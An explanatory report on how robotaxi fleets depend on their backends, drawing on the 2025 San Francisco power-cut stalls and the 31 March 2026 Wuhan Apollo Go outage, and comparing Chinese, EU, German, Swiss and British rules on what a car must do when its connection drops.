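# European and Polish robotaxi plans after the Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

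## How a robotaxi fleet depends on its control centre

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with or without a staff member on board. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software in the car that do all the driving under set conditions: sensors such as cameras and laser scanners, and computers that turn their signals into steering and braking. Robotaxis are an ordinary commercial service in parts of China and the United States. In spring 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Tech Brew, and Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone.

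On the evening of 31 March 2026, while European cities were preparing their own robotaxi services, about a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic. A hundred ordinary taxis would break down on the same evening only if something like a flood hit them all, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and connect to one backend, the operator's central servers and software. The severity of such an outage depends a good deal on how much each car needs the backend and what it does without it.

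### The levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives and the car helps, for instance by holding its lane and speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as motorway traffic jams, but a person must take over on request and has at least several seconds to do so. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within its limits, which may be a district, a speed or a kind of weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

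Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles problems. A Level 4 car cannot rely on anyone on board to intervene, so it must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Baidu and Waymo both class their robotaxis as Level 4. The level describes what the system was designed to do, so a car that does it badly keeps its level.

### One ride

When a passenger orders a car in an app, the backend picks one and sends it a destination. By then the operator has checked that the car is fit to drive and put it into service, which SAE International calls dispatching it. According to Tech Brew, routing, navigation and map maintenance commonly run on the same central systems. If the connection drops, a car can keep using its map and route only if they are stored on board.

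While driving, the car decides for itself when to brake, which lane to take and whether to wait for a cyclist. The transmission delay alone is a good reason not to leave these decisions to a control room. Waymo's messages take about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and its American support centres, and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 50 km/h a car travels about two metres in the shorter time and three and a half in the longer, not counting the time an operator needs to look at a screen.

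A robotaxi may encounter something it cannot interpret. In one of SAE International's examples, the car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote human assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

Passengers may also need help from a person. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes his rides in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025 in *Comparing Robotaxis*. He found that the help button in an Apollo Go car offered a choice between an SOS call and general support, while Waymo's led straight to an agent, who could make the car pull over but could not open its windows. Apollo Go's cars seemed to drop passengers only at exact, predetermined spots and waited if another car was there, so several robotaxis queued at one popular place. Waymo's cars looked for a free stretch of kerb instead.

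A robotaxi can therefore steer round a cyclist without the backend, but it needs the backend to receive its next booking, get guidance when its software can't resolve a situation, and let passengers talk to support staff.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, staff at a distance provide information that a car requests or approve a manoeuvre, while the car still drives itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car from a distance. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it for either.

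Waymo relies on remote assistants, who respond when a car requests help but do not watch the cars continuously. The car may reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. When Smith visited, Baidu instead had remote drivers in its Wuhan support centre take over Apollo Go cars that needed help, using controls like those of a car. Smith suspected that this had happened on some of the rides, including one in which the robotaxi got stuck between two streams of merging traffic.

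In practice, the line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, answered that its staff cannot steer them, and that a lorry whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used this tool outside training when the company replied.

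Remote driving needs a fast video link throughout. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Remote assistance tolerates delay much better, because the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions. But a car that waits for an answer before moving still depends on getting one. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request assistance, which would be the most useful figure for outsiders judging how much a fleet depends on its control room.

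The companies also assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this and points to a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

### Stopping in the lane and pulling over

When a car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe stop. The resulting stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International's definition allows the car to stop in its current path, move out of traffic first or return to its depot, depending on what has failed and where.

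A car that stops in the middle lane of an expressway is more dangerous than one on the hard shoulder, because other vehicles approach it at speed and its passengers cannot safely get out. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what should follow a minimal risk manoeuvre, treats the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop and a motorway lane as usually unsafe. It proposes that remote staff check whether the car can still reach the shoulder. That is sensible for a single broken car, but in a backend failure the staff may be unable to connect to the car.

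Traffic is slower on city streets, but a stopped car still blocks them. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that safety frameworks still focus on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping under uncertainty. This reduces the immediate risk of a crash but can leave a car in the way of traffic and emergency crews. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and holds that a stop should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if the car makes it without analysing its surroundings.

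A legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Stanford CIS (2022), argues that the standard should distinguish the stop a car can attain from the stop one should expect of it. Otherwise every car that reliably stops somewhere would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is the best anyone could expect. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to see whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can manage. But the car can still move and the shoulder is still there, so the commentary argues that the standard should count this as a failure of the automated driving system.

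The commentary does not discuss a lost connection, but its test is easy to extend to that case. If a vehicle has lost only its link to the backend and its sensors, brakes and steering still work, nothing about the vehicle or the road prevents it from leaving the lane, so one should expect it to pull over.

Several operators have told Markey that their cars are designed to do so, though these statements are not test results. Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving without contact until they find an appropriate place to stop. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described an automated pull-over that needs no connection. Motional was vaguer, promising a controlled stop "as appropriate for the roadway".

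### When many cars stop at once

A correlated failure is one in which many cars fail at once from a shared cause, such as a server fault, a bad software update or a lost network. Averages hide this risk. A signalling fault can also halt every train on a line, so The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) overstates the case when it calls this a kind of risk without parallel in conventional transport. But unlike a stopped train, stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance on the street.

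**Illustration 1: a shared fault (invented numbers).** A fleet has 1,000 cars on the road around the clock, and each stops in its lane by chance once every 10,000 hours. The fleet therefore has 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 stops an hour, or one every ten hours, which a single recovery crew could probably handle. A shared fault also stops 100 cars together once every 10,000 hours, or roughly every fourteen months. This adds 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 stops an hour, raising the average from 0.1 to 0.11.

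The fleet would look only slightly worse by that average, but independent faults would almost never produce the same event. At 0.1 stops an hour, the standard formula for unrelated chance events (the Poisson distribution) gives five or more stops in the same hour about once in 1,500 years. The odds against a hundred stops in an hour are a number with more than 250 zeros.

**Illustration 2: a queue for help (invented numbers).** A hundred cars ask for remote assistance at the same moment. Five helpers are on duty and each request takes three minutes, so five cars get moving every three minutes and the last five after 60 minutes. The average car stands for about half an hour. The same five helpers could answer 100 requests an hour all day, with no car waiting, if the requests arrived evenly. Ten helpers would still need half an hour to clear the queue.

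### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Something close to the second illustration had already happened in San Francisco, where a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car also sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

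Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the power cut, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening more cars were reaching junctions where the traffic lights were out, and their requests came in faster than staff could answer them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes cars idling while they waited. Smith notes from pictures in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stood in front of other Waymo cars. A car that gets its answer still cannot move if the car ahead is waiting for one, so the order in which staff take the requests matters as well as their number.

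The number of cars that stalled is slightly uncertain. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Waymo data behind such figures show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop more than once. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also jammed. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

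Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith is more critical of the cars and thinks that one that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet that a region has lost power, so cars at dark traffic lights need not contact remote assistance, Jain said at a city hearing in March 2026. Besides this main change, the company reported more training for its hotline staff, a system for ranking problems by urgency and better staffing for surges. It would not give the number of extra staff, the ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its cars had blocked the streets. From July 2026, a California law requires operators to connect emergency crews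 to a person within 30 seconds.

The fleet-wide message should shorten the queue in another blackout. But the backend has to send it to the cars, so it would be of little use if the same power cut took down the mobile network or if the backend had failed.

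## The Wuhan outage and China's response, March to July 2026

Police in Wuhan received the first calls about stopped Apollo Go cars at 20:57 on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police published a brief notice early the next morning. Because the news spread on 1 April, people often date the outage to April. AP (2026) described it as the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China. The outage came three months after the one in San Francisco.

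### The evening of 31 March

The cars stopped where they were, some in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Others stopped on the ring roads, which have no traffic lights, so the vehicles behind them approached at high speed. TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions, and videos of some circulated online. Police reported no injuries.

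One car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road with a passenger, Lu Guanggu, inside. Lu described the evening to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (Wang Zhen, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service picked up. After about half an hour, Lu heard an automated message in the car that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. The trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

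Bloomberg published a similar account from a 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name as Luka, and Insurance Journal also ran the report as *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*. It took him more than a dozen calls in 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out.

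A passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner had less trouble. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within a dozen or so seconds, mentioned a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. Red Star News first published this account, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes it at length.

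The passengers whom many headlines called "trapped" could open the doors, as a traffic officer confirmed in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They stayed inside because of the traffic, and some called the police from their seats because they were afraid to step out.

Accounts of the SOS button vary. TechNode reported that the buttons failed and the hotlines were busy. One passenger pressed the button several times and the system cut off the call each time, according to the news portal ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The same passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and Apollo Go's rescue staff still did not arrive. Yet the passenger near the corner got an answer in seconds. Either a shortage of agents during the surge in calls or a technical fault in some of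 the cars' call systems would explain the difference.

Police officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, let the passengers out and towed the vehicles away. By the early hours of 1 April they had reached everyone. Apollo Go offered Lu two free rides and two vouchers of 20 yuan (about €2.50) each, which Lu thought was too little. Another passenger, stranded on an elevated road and too frightened to get out, received one half-price coupon.

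### How many cars stopped

Police did not give the number of stranded robotaxis in their notice. The usual figure, "at least 100", comes from the traffic officer in The Paper's video. AP attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, but Bloomberg, working from the same statement, reported that the number was unclear, so AP may have merged the statement with the officer's remark. In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gave a range of 80 to 100 without naming a source. *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic*, from the news service of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), gave the highest figure, "hundreds", which nothing else supports.

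The best estimate is therefore about a hundred cars, but it rests on what one officer said during or just after a chaotic night. Baidu should be able to count the cars from its own records but has published no figure.

The estimate covers only about one in ten of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. Some of the others were presumably parked or charging, and some may have stopped without blocking anyone or prompting a call to the police. The fault may also have reached only part of the fleet, such as the cars that ran one software version or used one server. That would be a clue to the cause, but nobody has published the data needed to check it.

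### What is known about the cause

The police blamed a "system failure" in a preliminary finding. This is the only official explanation, and it leaves unclear whether the failure was in the cars' software, the backend or the connection between them.

The messages that passengers received are more specific. They came from Baidu's software and staff, so they are the closest thing to an explanation from the company. The screen in one car showed a message about the driving system, while the agent on the phone and the voice in Lu's car mentioned the network. Both could be right if the cars' software treats a lost connection as a fault in the driving system. The agent may also have been repeating a standard phrase on a busy evening.

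Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian News that a communication breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a driving software failure, because many cars had stopped at the same time. The simultaneous stops point to a shared cause, but a bad software update or a wrong command from the backend could also have caused them. The network messages make a broken connection the more likely explanation.

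If the link did break, the fault was probably on Baidu's side. Passengers made phone calls from the stopped cars, and at least one car's SOS line worked, which is evidence against a general failure of Wuhan's mobile network.

In July, a hundred days after the outage, ifeng stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and that this had triggered their "minimal risk strategy", which made them stop on the spot. It cited no investigation or person. In TechNode's report of 2 April, industry analysts had offered much the same explanation only as a possibility, alongside a flaw in the algorithms. In August and September, ifeng and FintecDaily again treated a cloud fault as established, though neither pointed to new evidence.

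This is still the most plausible explanation, but it raises the question of why the cars did not pull over. Lu's car later left the main carriageway, so the fault had not permanently disabled its steering or brakes. An industry insider told The Paper that a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars by design, and compared this with Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

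On 2 April, staff of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation had begun and that the authorities would publish its conclusions. As of early December 2026, no conclusions are known to have been published. Baidu did not respond to Reuters, AP or Bloomberg in the first days. It had still not commented on the cause at the end of April, and it did not answer questions that a Chinese outlet sent on 26 August. FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that the company had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed in its systems. Regulators elsewhere who wanted to learn from the outage had only press reports and passengers' accounts, unless Baidu or the Chinese authorities told them more in private.

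### Inspections and a licence freeze

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan for about four months. The first reports conflicted. Customer service told Jiemian News that operations had already resumed, and TechNode wrote of a gradual return, but on 1 April customer service also confirmed a citywide suspension.

On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, officials from the national ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport met to discuss road tests and pilot services. They told local authorities to inspect their own programmes, correct any problems, supervise safety more closely and improve their emergency response. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the ministries also planned for the state, local authorities and companies each to assess the technology's maturity and safety.

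The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), the English text of the announcement, refers to "recent safety events" and names neither Baidu nor Wuhan. The plural may be deliberate, since an automated car run by another company, Hello, had been in an accident in Zhuzhou in December 2025 that reportedly put two people in hospital. Still, Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) tied the order directly to the Wuhan outage, and the order's timing and emphasis on emergency response make that link hard to doubt.

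On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had taken the tougher step of suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles. According to the report, carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Cars that already had licences could keep running. Pony.ai and WeRide, Baidu's main Chinese competitors, both said their services were operating normally, and Pony.ai added that its preparations in two further cities were on schedule.

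The evidence for the freeze is weaker than the number of articles about it suggests. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the three ministries did not answer its questions. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (Parashuraman, 2026). Other outlets then reported the freeze as fact, including Semafor in *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

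There are still good reasons to believe it. China had done something similar in late 2024, when regulators froze approvals after Wuhan residents protested earlier that year that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators resumed approvals in early 2025. The Chinese business magazine Caixin later reported that several robotaxi companies had slowed their expansion after the outage, though it linked the slowdown to the inspections.

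Hu Minghe, writing for the business news site Bamboo Works, thought the pause might set the Chinese industry back by a year or more. The pause itself seems to have been much shorter. On 23 July San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* ("China again allows robotaxis to circulate"), reported that authorisations were in force again. The headline is misleading, because Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars were still carrying passengers after the freeze began. A few days later Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reported that Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, had obtained a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. The freeze lasted about three months, counting from Bloomberg's report, but its exact length is uncertain because no official announcement of the freeze or of its end is known.

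### The mandatory standard

China also adopted its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems that summer. The industry ministry had started drafting it in 2025, before the Wuhan outage, according to CCTV News in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The public consultation opened on 12 February 2026, nearly seven weeks before the outage, and closed on 13 April, the day before the ministries' meeting. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026) summarises the consultation draft, which already required a system to reach a minimal risk condition if it failed or left the conditions it was designed for.

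The drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (Wang Tiemei, 2026) describes the provisions most relevant to an outage like Wuhan's. Level 4 cars may use remote assistance, but the automated driving system must not depend on it to drive. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems, for example by stopping safely. The system may not switch itself off while the car is moving unless it can safely enter one of a few specified states, such as a safe stop.

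The Wuhan outage did not cause the standard, which had already been drafted in February, but the drafters may have added or sharpened these provisions because of it. The provisions fit the outage closely, and the drafters had two months between the end of the consultation and the June version. Digital Policy Alert does not mention remote assistance in its summary of the February draft, but the summary is short and could easily have left it out. Only a comparison of the two drafts would show whether the outage changed the text.

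The authorities approved the standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to cars, buses and lorries and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the vehicle. Wang Tiemei notes that the June version requires this file to explain how the system handles faults. Independent laboratories will then test the vehicle on a track, on public roads and in simulation. The ministry says the core requirements match those of the United Nations' global technical regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026.

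Whether the standard would have prevented the scenes on the ring roads depends largely on whether it makes a car leave the lane when it can. If ifeng's account of the cause is right, the cars in Wuhan lost their connection and stopped without help, which satisfies a narrow reading of the June draft. The problem was where they stopped. Wang Tiemei reads the draft as requiring a car that cannot reach the backend to slow down or pull over instead of stalling. In Digital Policy Alert's summary of the earlier draft, a car could reach a minimal risk condition by "controlled deceleration or safe roadside stopping", and a controlled deceleration can end in the middle lane. CCTV News reports that the final standard sets requirements for when and how a car carries out its minimal risk strategy.

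A vehicle standard is also poorly suited to fixing the problem of unanswered phones. Shanghai addressed this problem in its rules for tests and demonstration services, which took effect on 30 October. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running list of Chinese rules, says that an operator must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The operator needs one remote safety officer per car by default, though with approval one officer may look after up to three. Either ratio means far more remote staff per car than Waymo has on duty. The 15-minute limit is three times the wait promised on screens in Wuhan, but some passengers there waited far longer than 15 minutes. If a hundred cars stopped at once, an operator would need a large crew to comply. Shanghai is not known to have cited the Wuhan outage as a reason for the rules, and its earlier rules dated from 2021.

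Other rules could also be wrongly attributed to the outage. A public security ministry standard on how test vehicles should behave in traffic came into force on 1 July, but the ministry had issued it on 28 February, before the outage. In late August China's legislature published a draft revision of the road traffic safety law with a nine-article chapter on automated cars. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), presents the draft as a result of the outage. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated, and the entry cites no statement by the legislators. The outage may have made the revision more urgent, but this entry is poor evidence that it did.

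### The slow return to Wuhan

Apollo Go had paused in other cities too. In Dongguan, near Shenzhen, it reportedly carried out safety drills and vehicle inspections before a planned gradual return. Passengers saw test cars in Dongguan and Shenzhen again in late May, and by 26 June the app offered normal service in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou. Other cities, including Nanjing and Hefei, still had no service even though the app listed them as open. The returning robotaxis had blue-green paint and a new card showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. Baidu has not said whether it also changed how a car behaves when it loses its connection, which matters more than these changes.

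In Wuhan, rows of robotaxis sat under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The app still listed the city as open, but no cars were available to order. Wang Tiemei found that many residents wanted the service back. A 10-kilometre trip had cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi, and people liked that the cars were clean and had no driver who might refuse a fare or demand more money. Some drivers were glad the robotaxis were gone and said traffic flowed better without them.

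When licensing resumed in July, Wuhan still had no robotaxi service. The first reports of bookable cars came on 3 August, covering the economic development zone in the south-west, neighbouring Caidian, and Hanyang. Users in the development zone completed rides, while some in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. The service covered the outskirts but not the busy centre.

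Even this limited return may not have been fully commercial. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in November the Wuhan authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for restoring its commercial pilot in stages. Huxiu also writes that some areas had gradually resumed operation. The August rides may have been part of the tests, or the service may have shrunk again since. Either way, nearly eight months after the outage Baidu had not restored normal service in the city where, by its own account, its robotaxis had first covered their direct operating costs.

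## What European law already required when a car loses its connection

In the European Union, a robotaxi needs approval at two levels. An authority approves the vehicle model under Union-wide technical rules, and each member state decides whether and where such vehicles may carry passengers. When the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, Germany already had national rules, in place since 2021. Switzerland, which is not a member state, had its own ordinance but relied on the Union's approvals for the vehicles. Britain had passed a comprehensive act in 2024 but had brought very little of it into force.

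These laws regulate how a single car must stop, and some of their wording would make the stops on Wuhan's ring roads hard to defend. None of them has a rule for a whole fleet stopping at once.

### The four sets of rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and so covers robotaxis. Type approval is the official confirmation that a vehicle model meets the requirements for sale or use. The regulation binds all member states, including Poland, but they can still regulate traffic and the safe operation of local transport services.

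A manufacturer can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year across the Union under a small-series scheme that exempts them from some of the ordinary approval rules. In 2022 the European Commission planned to have requirements for unlimited production ready by July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves. This amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, a week before the outage, and did not change the definitions of the minimal risk manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition.

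In Germany, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the procedure in detail. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and a second authority, usually at state level, approves the area where it may drive. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving system remotely. Companies still developing a system can apply for a test permit instead.

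The Swiss Federal Council's ordinance on automated driving (*Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren*, 2024) took effect on 1 March 2025. A driverless vehicle normally needs an EU type approval, and the canton where it is registered must approve its operating area. Cantons do not have to process applications until March 2028.

Britain planned to regulate both the vehicle and the service. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise an individual vehicle or a whole type. An "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A company that runs cars with nobody on board in charge also needs an operator's licence, and a permit scheme covers passenger services.

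Almost none of this applied on 31 March 2026. Only the general provisions in Part 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* took effect when it passed. Two more sections took effect on 1 January 2026 and extended older rules on tampering and vehicle parts to software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Three others took effect only so that ministers could start writing regulations. The provisions on passenger permits did not take effect until 15 May, according to a separate Digital Policy Alert entry. Britain therefore had ordinary traffic law, written for human drivers, and no specific answer to any of the four questions in the table.

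| | What must the car do when the link drops? | Where may it stop? | Who must respond, and how fast? | Does a rule cover many cars failing at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Follow the manufacturer's safety concept, which the authority checks | In the safest possible place | A remote operator, if the concept includes one; no time limit | No, though tests must show that the system does not block lanes with too many stops |
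| Germany | Bring itself to a minimal risk condition | In a place that is as safe as possible | The technical supervisor, without culpable delay | No |
| Switzerland | No express rule for robotaxis | As under the EU type approval | An operator, "in good time"; the vehicle's keeper must arrange removal promptly | Not expressly, but the service must have enough operators and must not obstruct traffic |
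| Britain | No specific rule in force | No specific rule in force | No specific rule in force | No |

### When the link drops

Germany has the clearest rule. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle must have a sufficiently stable radio link, above all to the technical supervisor. If the link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The act does not specify how long the link must be down to count as broken, so a car can presumably keep driving through a gap of a second or two. The rule also does not clearly cover a backend fault that leaves the supervisor's link working.

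The EU regulation has no equivalent. A car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or when a fault in the vehicle prevents it from driving. Losing the connection to the backend is not necessarily either of these. The European Commission defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, and excludes choosing destinations and scheduling trips. A car that can perform the driving task with its own equipment can still drive without the connection, so the regulation does not oblige it to stop. But if the manufacturer has listed a working connection among the car's operating conditions, losing it takes the car outside those conditions and it must stop.

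The answer therefore depends on the safety concept, the manufacturer's account of how the vehicle stays safe when something fails. The manufacturer must analyse the loss of connectivity and problems with the remote operator, and must explain what happens when the car requests help and receives none. It must also describe any backend that the car needs for safe operation. The approval authority must check how the car handles connection problems, faults in systems outside the vehicle and the absence of the remote operator.

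An applicant that has never considered a backend outage should fail this examination. But the regulation does not prescribe how cars must respond to one, so a manufacturer whose cars finish their trips without a connection and one whose cars pull over within a minute could both obtain approval.

The Swiss ordinance expressly requires a minimal risk manoeuvre after a lost connection only for automated parking, where equipment in the car park may be guiding the car. On the road, a driverless vehicle must perform the manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its design conditions or when the vehicle or its automated driving system has a serious fault. It is debatable whether a lost link is such a fault. The drafters did consider lost links, because the car's data recorder must log every interruption of the link to the operator. An operator must also supervise the vehicle for as long as it is in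 service, so a car that kept driving for long without a link would probably break the rules anyway.

This thin treatment of connections was deliberate. UVEK's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren Erläuterungen* (2024), from the Swiss transport department, explains that Swiss, EU and international rules concentrate on automation, while connectivity still plays a subordinate role. The link to the operator is the only connection the Swiss ordinance expressly requires for driverless vehicles.

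### Whether a car may stop in its lane

It seems most likely that the cars in Wuhan lost only their backend. If so, whether European law would have permitted the stops depends on a few words in its text.

The EU defines the minimal risk condition leniently, as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not specify a lane. A car stopped in the fast lane of a ring road could meet this definition on paper, though that is debatable because whether stopping reduces the risk depends on the alternative. A stopped car is safer than one that keeps driving without detecting its surroundings, but probably more dangerous than one that can still detect them, steer and move with the traffic.

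The rule on the manoeuvre is stricter and requires the car to come to a standstill "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". A fast lane does not qualify if the car can reach a hard shoulder or an exit. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h stops in less than six seconds and about 62 metres, which is hardly enough to cross several lanes. But the car may brake more gently, and the regulation does not limit how far it may drive before stopping.

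These two provisions match the Stanford commentary's distinction between an attainable stop and an expected one. A car in the same position as those in Wuhan could meet the definition and still break the rule on where to stop.

A manufacturer would probably defend itself with the word "possible". It could argue that its car cannot change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so its own lane is the safest place it can reach. The regulation gives this argument some support, because authorities have to test lane changes only on vehicles that can make them. But the defence is weak for a robotaxi that changes lanes in ordinary city driving, because it has to take these tests, and one of them requires a lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

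The tests still leave a gap. An authority must check how the car reacts to a connection problem and must see it change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it does not have to test the two together. A car could therefore pass without anyone having watched it lose its connection in the middle lane of an expressway.

A car that stops in a bad place is also hard to move. Under the EU regulation, it may leave the minimal risk condition only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. If the backend has failed, the car has to stay where it is until the backend recovers. A remote operator may ask a stationary car to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, but needs a connection to send the request. The remaining option is for staff at the scene to drive the car at walking pace, which some vehicles allow either from inside or with a remote control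 from no more than 10 metres away.

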